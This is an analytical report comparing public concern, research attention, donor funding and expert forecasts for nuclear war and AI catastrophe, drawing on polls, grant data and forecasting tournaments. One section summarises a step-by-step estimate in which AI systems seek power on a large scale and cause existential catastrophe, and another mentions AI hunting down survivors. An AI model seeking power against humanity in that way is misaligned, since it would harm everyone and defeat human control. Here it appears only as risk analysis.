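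One item combines nuclear weapons with germs and poison gas, and the other describes a military system, so the two do not cleanly compare nuclear war with AI. Someone might also fear a runaway defence system because it could start a nuclear war, as in the scenarios where AI and nuclear weapons form a single danger.

Americans were also alarmed about AI in a Politico and Public First poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Worry about AI has probably grown since then, but we can't use the 19-point difference to measure the growth,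 because "moderate risk" and "somewhat likely" are too different.

The September poll took place just after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, so the danger of AI was in the news. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Yet hardly anyone names AI when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. In recent 2026 polls, no more than 1% named the advancement of computers and technology. Americans' fear of AI now resembles their fear of nuclear war in 1982, in that it is widespread when a pollster raises the subject but hardly anyone mentions it when asked to name problems themselves.

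One international poll found about as much concern about AI as about nuclear weapons. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. *Existential threats*, the group's report, says that 60% considered AI a significant threat and 58% considered nuclear weapons a source of insecurity. The second figure probably understates how many people see nuclear war as a threat, because someone who believes in deterrence might think nuclear weapons make their country safer and still fear nuclear war.

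Fear of AI does not appear to have pushed out fear of nuclear war. Rendall mentions a theory that people have a "finite pool of worry" and struggle to focus on several dangers at once. If that applied here, worry about nuclear war should have fallen as worry about AI rose, but it stayed the same in the Ipsos surveys for 2024 and 2025. When fear of nuclear war jumped in Britain in 2022, people did not choose the other causes of extinction less often either, although respondents who had previously chosen fewer than three could add nuclear war without dropping anything.

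These results are about worry, and the theory may work better for attention, because people can tell a pollster that they fear ten things but cannot think about all ten at once.

### Are younger people less afraid?

Fear of nuclear war does not seem to depend on remembering the Cold War. In YouGov's American poll of August 2025, 61% of people aged 18 to 29, all born after the Soviet Union collapsed, chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. The figure was 56% among those aged 65 or over, and 54% and 50% in the two age groups in between. The margin of error was 3.8 points for the whole sample and larger for each age group, so we should not conclude that the young are more afraid than the old.

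In April 2023, YouGov also found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons, but it did find one for AI. Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, twice the share among those aged 65 or over. In 2025, when people were asked to choose up to three causes, 21% of the youngest group and 11% of the oldest chose AI.

Younger people are also more likely to expect a major war. Emerson College surveyed 1,000 likely US voters in March 2026, less than a month after the war with Iran began. Van Wassbergen reports in *Nearly 2 in 3 Americans see next world war on horizon* that 75% of those under 50 thought a world war was likely within four years, compared with 54% of those over 50.

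Fading memories may affect knowledge more than fear. In 2019, according to Rendall, about a quarter of young Russians could not name any occasion when a nuclear bomb had been used. The deaths of people who lived through the Cold War therefore explain less of the supposed decline in concern than Moniz and others suggest, at least among ordinary citizens. These polls do not address Pelopidas's worry about leaders who have never lived through a nuclear crisis.

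### Nuclear anxiety

A person who ticks "very concerned" about nuclear war in a survey may forget about it a minute later. Psychologists who study nuclear anxiety want to know whether the threat affects people's mood and daily lives.

In the early 1960s, Gallup asked Americans whether fears about nuclear war or fallout had affected their outlook on life or their plans for the future. About 30% described a general dread or fear, 11% said it was hard to plan ahead, and 10% were pessimistic and unsure they would wake up each day. The wording assumed that people had such fears, which may have encouraged them to report some.

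After Russia invaded Ukraine, Abanoub Riad of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic noticed a similar anxiety in the people around him. The news was full of Russian nuclear threats and of fighting at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. He and his colleagues gave a questionnaire to almost 600 Czech university students and published the results in 2023. They had to adapt questions from Cold War studies because they could find no reliable modern ones.

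The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* reports that about 40% of the students surveyed felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war and thought it very possible in their lifetimes. Women were slightly more anxious than men. General anxiety was higher among students who followed the news more often, and students who were already anxious or depressed tended to be much more anxious about nuclear war.

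Riad's team questioned the students only once, so it could not tell whether the news made students anxious or anxious students checked the news more often. It also had no earlier measurement to show how much difference the invasion had made. University students near a war are not typical of the public. The study is good evidence that many educated young people felt troubled by nuclear war in 2022, but it does not show how common such anxiety is elsewhere or whether it lasted.

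### In what sense has the public forgotten?

In polls, majorities in many countries still describe nuclear war as a serious threat, and so do young adults. In the United States, more people expect a nuclear war within ten years than do not.

The claim about salience is largely right, since few people mention nuclear war when they describe their country's problems. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) also treats low salience and low knowledge as typical of the public's attitudes to these weapons. But attention also came and went during the Cold War. Fear of war, the spread of nuclear weapons and communism were the leading answers to Gallup's question from the mid-1950s into the 1960s, and fear of war led again in January 1985. In October 1982, though, Americans named war about as rarely as they do now. Hardly anyone mentions AI either, so it has not replaced nuclear war as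 a public concern.

Polls of the public can't settle whether governments, researchers and funders have neglected nuclear war, but they help explain why politicians hear so little about it. Most Americans took no action against nuclear weapons even in the 1980s, when 77% of them supported a mutual freeze. The letters and marches came from a small minority who, according to Fiske, thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed they could help prevent it. Rendall notes that no large antinuclear movement has emerged in recent years, despite a new arms race and the war in Ukraine. Losing that active minority would be enough to produce the silence that members of Congress describe to Grego, even if everyone else were as frightened as before.

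## Have researchers, funders and the press turned away?

The public's silence about nuclear war matters more because psychologists mostly stopped working on it too. Kause and colleagues counted the studies of people's responses to nuclear weapons since the late 1980s and found hardly any for about two decades in the middle of that period.

### A gap in the research

A January 2024 search of Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic articles, returned 18,505 results after duplicates were removed. Screening titles and abstracts for relevance left about 400. Reading those in full left 256 articles, about seven a year, with data on what people thought, felt, did or knew about nuclear weapons.

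Many of the articles appeared around the end of the Cold War and many between 2020 and 2024, with few in between. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the fewest appeared between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. Researchers publish more every year on nearly everything, so even a steady number of articles would have been a shrinking share of research. Kause told the association that she had studied risk for ten years without coming across nuclear weapons in her own field. By comparison, researchers published about five times as many articles on emotions and climate change in 15 years, and almost ten times as many on the psychology of COVID-19 in two years.

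The recent articles also address different questions. Between 1987 and 1995, the researchers often worked in psychology, education or medicine, and they studied worry about nuclear war (often in children and teenagers), psychic numbing and activism. The newer researchers are mostly political scientists and specialists in international relations, who study when people would approve of a nuclear strike or which nuclear policies they support. Zia Mian, one of Kause's co-authors, says in Princeton SPIA's *Renewed Interest in People’s Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the team found very few recent studies of worry, anxiety or political activism. The revival since 2020 has therefore produced more evidence about Americans' support for using nuclear weapons than about their fear of them.

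Few researchers stay with the subject. Of the 483 authors, 84% published only one of the articles, and 95 of the 145 journals published only one. Only eight articles measured feelings with a questionnaire already tested for reliability. A single article, which counted votes in American referendums on the nuclear freeze, accounts for 284,012 of the 643,803 participants.

The search could have missed a good deal. It covered only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it left out reports by pollsters and campaign groups and anything that Russian or Chinese researchers published only in their own languages. The team excluded studies of clinical mental health. They also did not look for research on the weapons themselves, strategy or arms control, so the gap in the middle of the U does not show that research in those fields also declined. Because the search ended less than two years after Russia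 invaded Ukraine, it probably found only the earliest studies the invasion prompted.

Kause and colleagues also had to make judgement calls about which articles to include. When two of them first tested their selection rules, they disagreed too often and had to rewrite them. With the new rules they agreed on 95% of a sample of 1,745, and Kause screened the rest alone. They also added 19 articles by hand that were missing from the database results.

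None of this is likely to have created a twenty-year gap, because the same rules applied to every year. The count may even understate the fall, because it starts in 1987, just after the busiest years of the freeze movement. The left side of the U therefore shows only the end of an earlier boom.

### Who pays to reduce nuclear risk

Much of the work outside government to reduce nuclear danger depends on a handful of private foundations. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put their combined giving at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. Toma had worked at the Peace and Security Funders Group, which keeps the main database of such grants.

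In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it was leaving the nuclear field. Its own account, *Nuclear Challenges*, describes $100 million in grants between 2015 and 2020, then $30 million in parting grants to help the field adjust. The foundation made its last nuclear grants in 2022.

Estimates of how much funding the field lost vary widely. On Toma's figures, MacArthur had supplied about a third of the money. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* quotes two higher shares: 54% of $51.9 million in 2018, from the funders' database, and 45% of an $81 million field, from ORS Impact, which evaluated MacArthur's nuclear programme. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Foundations often commit several years of money at once, which can make the total for a single year unusually high, while Toma averaged MacArthur's grants over seven years.

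The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from the same database, which rise from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fall to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. These totals are uncertain. The 2018 figure is far above the $51.9 million that Longview quotes for the same year, perhaps because foundations had reported more grants in the meantime. If so, the 2021 figure may also have been too low. But if the downward trend is right, giving had already fallen steeply before MacArthur left.

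Toma expected the funding gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million. She forecast that the field's total would be $42 million a year after the withdrawal, but others put it at about $30 million. Gross, in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, still puts the total at $40–50 million in 2026 and says it will fall further now that MacArthur has withdrawn. That range looks like the total from before the withdrawal.

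Funding has since partly recovered. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call, and in January 2026 the funders awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

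Carnegie Corporation of New York announced $8.2 million of its own grants the same day, but its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists eight grants that are its share of the consortium's projects. With those counted once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million. Carnegie had awarded another $3.2 million three months earlier. It has averaged about $4 million a year since 1983, not adjusted for inflation, so it is clearly giving more than it used to. Still, all these grants total about $14 million, slightly less than MacArthur alone used to give in an average year.

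Many good projects still go unfunded. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the consortium received "promising proposals" seeking more than $68 million in its first round, about twelve times what it awarded. The second call closed in May, and the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish member of the consortium, expected decisions in late autumn or winter.

### Spending on weapons and spending on risk

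Toma compares the foundations' $47 million with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear forces. The foundations' money would cover about six and a half hours of that spending. Her annual figure is one-tenth of what the Congressional Budget Office expected the forces to cost from 2021 to 2030. In 2025 the office raised its ten-year projection to $946 billion for 2025–2034, or about $95 billion a year.

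Most of this money buys missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads and pays the people who operate them, but some of it reduces risk, for example through better sensors that can prevent false alarms and better locks that can prevent unauthorized launches. The US Energy Department has also recently spent more than $2 billion a year to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, many times what all the foundations give. Toma's comparison therefore makes the effort to reduce nuclear risk look smaller than it is. She argues for private money on the grounds that governments pursue their own security, which can conflict with everyone else's, and that outsiders need to be able to check them. Few defence ministries would pay a researcher to argue that the ministry's strategy is dangerous.

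### How much donors give to AI safety

Private donors now give far more to AI safety than to nuclear security. The table shows the largest AI safety funders listed by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
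| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, gave about nine times as much to AI safety in 2025 as all foundations together gave to nuclear security in Toma's typical year. If the nuclear total is now nearer $30 million, it gave about fourteen times as much. Including other AI safety funders would widen the gap, but some of them pass on grants from others, so adding them all up could count some money twice.

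The 2026 column consists of plans and estimates. For instance, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* explains that the Longview figure is extrapolated from the first half of the year. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is firmer but may be incomplete, since it covers only the grants listed on its website.

The growth in giving to AI safety is recent. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That may be a narrower category than Manifund's, so giving may have grown by less than the two figures suggest.

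The figures for both fields cover only donations from independent donors. They leave out money from governments, which pay for most work on securing nuclear material, and from companies, including the AI companies that employ their own safety researchers.

### Press coverage and expertise

Complaints about press coverage of nuclear weapons are common but rarely come with numbers. In 2024 the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, published an article claiming that plastic drinking straws have drawn more attention than nuclear weapons since the Cold War. In a description of a grant to train journalists in nuclear issues, Carnegie says that media coverage of the subject "remains limited". Neither gives a count of stories or shows how coverage has changed since the 1980s.

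In a poll by Atomic Reporters and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, two non-profit groups, journalists said the biggest obstacle to reporting on nuclear weapons was getting access to information, followed by a lack of technical knowledge. Alicia Inez Guzman, who covers the subject for Searchlight New Mexico, a non-profit news organization, told the Canadian centre that newsrooms no longer have enough reporters even for crime, housing and politics. If she is right, coverage of nuclear weapons fell partly because newsrooms cut staff, which would have happened whatever readers were worried about.

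Exceptions include the series *The New York Times* began in 2024. A count of articles over time would need to separate those about the risk of nuclear war from those about weapons programmes and diplomacy. Many front-page articles about Iran's nuclear programme, for example, have had little to do with whether existing weapons might go off.

Gross also worries that expertise is disappearing. He writes that universities, think tanks and government offices devoted to nuclear policy have shrunk, and that young people find it harder to make a career in the field. He gives no figures on staff or posts, but he points to the inspections under New START and earlier treaties, which trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats. Now that the inspections have ended, these people have no obvious way to pass on their skills, and rebuilding that capacity would take years.

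In 2022 Toma predicted, with very high confidence, a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Not everyone has left, and the consortium's 500 applications suggest that many people still want to work on nuclear risk. But the number of applications is a poor measure of how much expertise survives. Researchers may apply because their jobs are about to end, and money also attracts people who are new to the subject.

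### Nuclear war on official lists of risks

In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, a list of 35 "plausible" events that could disrupt the country. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives objected that nuclear weapons were not on it. The list did include the break-up of Canada, rule by billionaires and AI running wild.

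World war is also on the list, however, and the list consists of events rather than weapons, so world war may have been meant to cover the nuclear case. But someone planning for a world war might think of conscription and broken supply chains without considering fallout. A nuclear weapon could also go off by accident, or in a regional war between India and Pakistan.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* raises the same difficulty. Each year the Forum asks experts from business, government and universities to rate the severity of more than 30 risks. It groups nuclear weapons with biological and chemical weapons and hazards in a single item, which ranks outside the top ten for both the next two years and the next ten. But armed conflict between states ranks fifth for the next two years, and some respondents who chose it must have been thinking of nuclear powers. The harmful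 effects of AI rank 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten.

The Doomsday Clock covered only nuclear weapons when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created it in 1947. The *Bulletin* began considering climate change in 2007, and biological threats and AI later. In 2026 it set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever.

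Journalists reporting the Doomsday Clock's new setting now have to explain several dangers in one story, so nuclear war may get less space than it did when the clock covered only nuclear weapons. But people who care about climate change or AI now also hear about nuclear weapons every January. The *Bulletin* widened the clock's scope to include climate change years before advanced AI became a public concern.

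### Did AI take the attention?

Most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Psychologists abandoned the subject in the 1990s. Toma notes that another large donor, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, had closed its nuclear programme before MacArthur left. In November 2021, Narang wrote in *New Research Program Analyzes Public Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons had "fallen through the cracks of public consciousness", and that many foundations and policymakers were very worried about it. ChatGPT, which brought AI to most people's attention, appeared a year later.

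MacArthur's reasons for leaving had nothing to do with AI either. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* explains that in 2015 MacArthur aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles. The 2020 evaluation found that its grantees had done valuable work but that MacArthur had no "line-of-sight" to the kind of agreements it wanted. Nuclear security was also one of four large programmes with a time limit. The other three, on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate change, have also ended or are ending, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

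MacArthur later put money into AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces a five-year initiative by ten foundations, and MacArthur has made $10 million in related grants. But the initiative covers work, education, the arts, democracy and security, so little of it is likely to resemble what Coefficient Giving funds. It also came years after MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field.

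AI could still be preventing a recovery. One reason to think so is the "finite pool of worry", the theory that fear of one danger leaves less room for fear of others. The psychologist Elke Weber used it to explain why people tend to worry less about climate change when they have more immediate troubles.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test on a large scale the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues questioned the same British residents before the pandemic and again in 2020. Their concern about the climate hardly fell, although the hypothesis predicts that a frightening new disease would reduce it.

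Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. When people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about climate change. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. If the same is true of AI and nuclear war, news about AI could temporarily draw attention away from nuclear war without making people less afraid of it. That would fit the polls, where fear of nuclear war has persisted while fear of AI has grown.

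Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the closest test involving AI. Critics had argued that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or treating some groups unfairly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various dangers.

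Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of crowding out, in which hearing about one danger drives out fear of another. But both dangers came from AI, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test concern about nuclear war. Reading something alarming about AI may make people more wary of AI in general, which would not carry over to nuclear weapons. The experiments also measured how a few headlines affected stated concern, while the complaint that nuclear war has been forgotten is mostly about what people think of unprompted over months and years. A closer test would show some people several weeks of AI news and then ask them an open question about the world's dangers.

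Money, unlike worry, has to be divided between causes. Gross thinks funders have moved from nuclear policy to pandemics, AI and climate change. The strongest evidence for this would be the same donors cutting their nuclear grants while increasing their AI grants. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI donor, was never one of the main supporters of nuclear security, so most of its AI money probably did not come out of nuclear budgets. But it could have provided several times the funding that MacArthur withdrew, and donors who rank AI first have a reason not to do so. In that sense, AI has probably cost the nuclear field money it might otherwise have received since 2021.

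Some donors concerned about AI have also brought new money to nuclear security. Longview entered the field because MacArthur was leaving it. When Carnegie set up the consortium, the foundation's president, Louise Richardson, said she hoped to attract both the traditional supporters of peace work and funders concerned about existential threats and new technologies.

Research on nuclear war may be easier to fund when it is linked to AI. Gross recalls that after the Cold War, arms control scholars kept their funding by presenting themselves as specialists in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which worried governments more at the time. Something similar may be happening now. All seven grants that Carnegie announced in October 2025 were for studying how new technologies affect nuclear risk, and Longview's nuclear fund gives particular attention to AI. The danger is that older problems, such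 as how to restart inspections, will look dull by comparison. But there is little sign of that in the consortium's first round, where none of the 12 project titles mentions AI and one project tries to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from public sources.

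## How likely is each catastrophe?

Private donors now give at least nine times as much to AI safety as to nuclear security. One justification would be that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear one, but researchers can only estimate the two probabilities. They do so by counting past events, modelling the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, or asking people for their judgement.

### Where the estimates come from

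Forecasters have almost no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war, and even skilled ones disagree about which cases to count. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, asked skilled forecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10% of humanity. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that most started from a rate of zero, since nothing like that has happened. Some counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which makes one or two in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which brought the count back to zero. One team noted that these choices could change the final estimate by a factor of ten or more.

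Some forecasters set an upper limit on the probability using the "rule of three": if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*. For 77 years, it gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year. This limit rules out very little, because at that rate a nuclear catastrophe before 2100 would be about 95% likely.

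There is no record from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The rule of three applies only to years in which the event could have happened, and no AI system has yet been capable of overpowering humanity. Just as the absence of plane crashes in 1850 was not evidence that flying was safe, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is not evidence that AI is safe.

A model of the steps can replace some of the missing history. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built one for AI systems that can plan and that outperform people at important tasks. Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the institute, lists his estimates:

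- a 65% chance that building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070;
- an 80% chance that people then have strong incentives to build and use them;
- a 40% chance that systems which never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones which do but still look attractive;
- a 65% chance that some systems in use then seek power on a large scale, causing, for example, more than $1 trillion of damage.

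Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones had happened, so he could multiply the probabilities to get about 14%. Multiplying by the probabilities of further steps gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe.

A model like this shows which probabilities two people disagree about, but small differences in each one can produce a large difference in the result. The product would be 25% if each of the four probabilities were ten percentage points higher and 6% if each were ten points lower. Such a model also leaves out any route to disaster that its builder did not think of.

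For nuclear war, some forecasters estimated the chance that each known near miss would have ended in war, much like the earlier calculation with 15 close calls. These models also depend on judgement, especially for steps that nobody has ever observed.

Individual estimates can differ enormously. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Researchers usually report the median answer, which a few extreme answers barely affect, but a median does not correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

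### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people chosen because they had forecast short-range questions accurately in the past. The other 80 were experts, some in AI or nuclear weapons and others in existential risk generally or in unrelated fields.

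The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, where they compared forecasts, tried to persuade each other and wrote down their main arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and the published medians come from the final stage.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so it also asked participants to predict the others' forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about questions whose answers nobody can check for decades. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at it are also accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are accurate on long-range ones.

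According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

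The table compares AI with nuclear weapons. The specialists are AI experts in the AI column and nuclear experts in the nuclear column.

| Group | Outcome | By the end of | AI | Nuclear weapons | More likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | Nuclear |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | Nuclear |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | Nuclear |
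| Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | AI |
| Specialists | Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 1% | Nuclear |
| Specialists | Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 8% | AI |
| Specialists | Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.02% | Equal |
| Specialists | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | AI |

Whether nuclear weapons or AI ranks as the greater risk depends on who is forecasting, whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction, and the date. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Specialists thought AI was more likely to cause either. The rankings for 2050 are the same. In the forecasts for 2030, however, nuclear weapons are at least as likely as AI to cause either outcome, which makes sense because the weapons already exist.

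Superforecasters could, without contradicting themselves, rank nuclear war as the more likely catastrophe and AI as the more likely cause of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, while an AI system could hunt down survivors. Superforecasters' median forecasts suggest that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

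Specialists and superforecasters both rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although the specialists' estimates for each were seven to eight times higher. Ord rated AI a hundred times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause existential catastrophe, which is a wider category than extinction. Most of the difference comes from his estimate for AI, because his nuclear estimate of 0.1% lies between the two groups' median estimates for nuclear weapons.

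### Faster AI progress than forecasters expected

Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis, still uses those forecasts.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models also scored higher than expected on three standard tests. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%.

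These mistakes matter because many arguments about AI risk in the tournament turned on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world comparably. On that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.)

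Nobody asked how the same assumption would change the chance of an AI catastrophe. If superforecasters had raised that forecast by the same factor, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 9%, above their 4% for nuclear weapons. They may therefore have ranked nuclear weapons first only because they expected AI to develop slowly.

But faster progress does not mean that AI systems will be dangerous. A participant could have been wrong about the mathematics contest and right that AI would struggle to kill people scattered across the world. Superforecasters were also about as accurate as specialists across all 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers, and neither group beat a simple forecast that current trends would continue. The institute found no meaningful relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The results are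 a reason to doubt the superforecasters' timetable for AI, but we can't use them to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe.

### What nuclear specialists think

Only 13 nuclear experts in the tournament estimated the probability of nuclear catastrophe. The institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, later asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers, which were collected between March and May 2024.

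The median specialist said 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median of 401 members of the public 10%. The middle half of the specialists' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. People who gave low numbers cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945 and leaders' fear of retaliation, while those who gave high numbers cited worse relations between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control.

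Specialists also estimated how particular events before 2030 would change the risk. The median specialist thought that a conflict between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in one year would roughly triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but put the chance of such a conflict at 5%. The median specialist gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and thought it would increase the risk by a factor of 2.3.

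If one person held all these median views, they would put the chance of a Russian-American conflict followed by a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5% × 15.5%, or about 0.8%. For an invasion of Taiwan, the equivalent chance would be 25% × 11.5%, or about 2.9%. Taiwan would therefore matter more because an invasion is more likely, even though a Russian-American conflict would add more danger if it happened. The calculation is only illustrative, because different specialists answered the two questions and the conflict or invasion might not be what causes the catastrophe.

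Specialists thought that governments could reduce the danger considerably. The median specialist estimated that a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%. If each state reviewed its systems for ways they could cause a mistaken launch, that alone would cut the risk by 20%. A package of six measures, including a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems, would halve it. But the specialists gave both the network and the reviews only a 15% chance of going ahead.

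The survey is much better evidence about nuclear war than the forecasts of the tournament's 13 experts, but its threshold of 10 million deaths is far lower than the tournament's 10% of humanity. The survey also included no matching forecast about AI, so its 5% cannot be compared directly with the AI experts' 12%.

### From 5% by 2045 to a yearly rate

A forecast for 2045 and one for 2100 are easier to compare as yearly rates. If *P* is the total probability over *n* years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). The specialists' 5% covers about 21 years, from the spring of 2024 to 2045, so the yearly rate is 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or 0.24%.

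At that rate, the chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 0.99756. The chance of a catastrophe in the roughly 76 years between 2024 and 2100 is then 1 − 0.99756^76, or about 0.17, so a 5% risk by 2045 implies a risk of about 17% by 2100.

| Group in the 2024 survey | Forecast by 2045 | Yearly rate | By 2100, at the same rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 0.24% | 17% |
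| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | 4% |
| Public | 10% | 0.50% | 32% |

The figures in the last column are calculations, not forecasts that anyone in the survey made.

A constant rate assumes that 2090 will be as dangerous as 2030, whatever happens to arsenals, alliances and technology. Forecasters in 2022 did not think the danger was so steady. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on forecasts of nuclear risk in 2022, gives a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year. This is higher than the rate implied by the 2024 specialists' forecast, even though a full-scale war is a much narrower outcome than 10 million deaths.

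The calculation also assumes that we would learn nothing by reaching 2045 safely. Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that nuclear deterrence is badly flawed, and that it is otherwise completely sound. If it is flawed, a catastrophe by 2045 is 50% likely. The specialist's forecast for 2045 is still 5%, but the forecast for 2100 is only about 9%, because reaching 2045 safely would be evidence that deterrence is sound. Two people who agree about 2045 can therefore have forecasts for 2100 that differ by a factor of nearly two.

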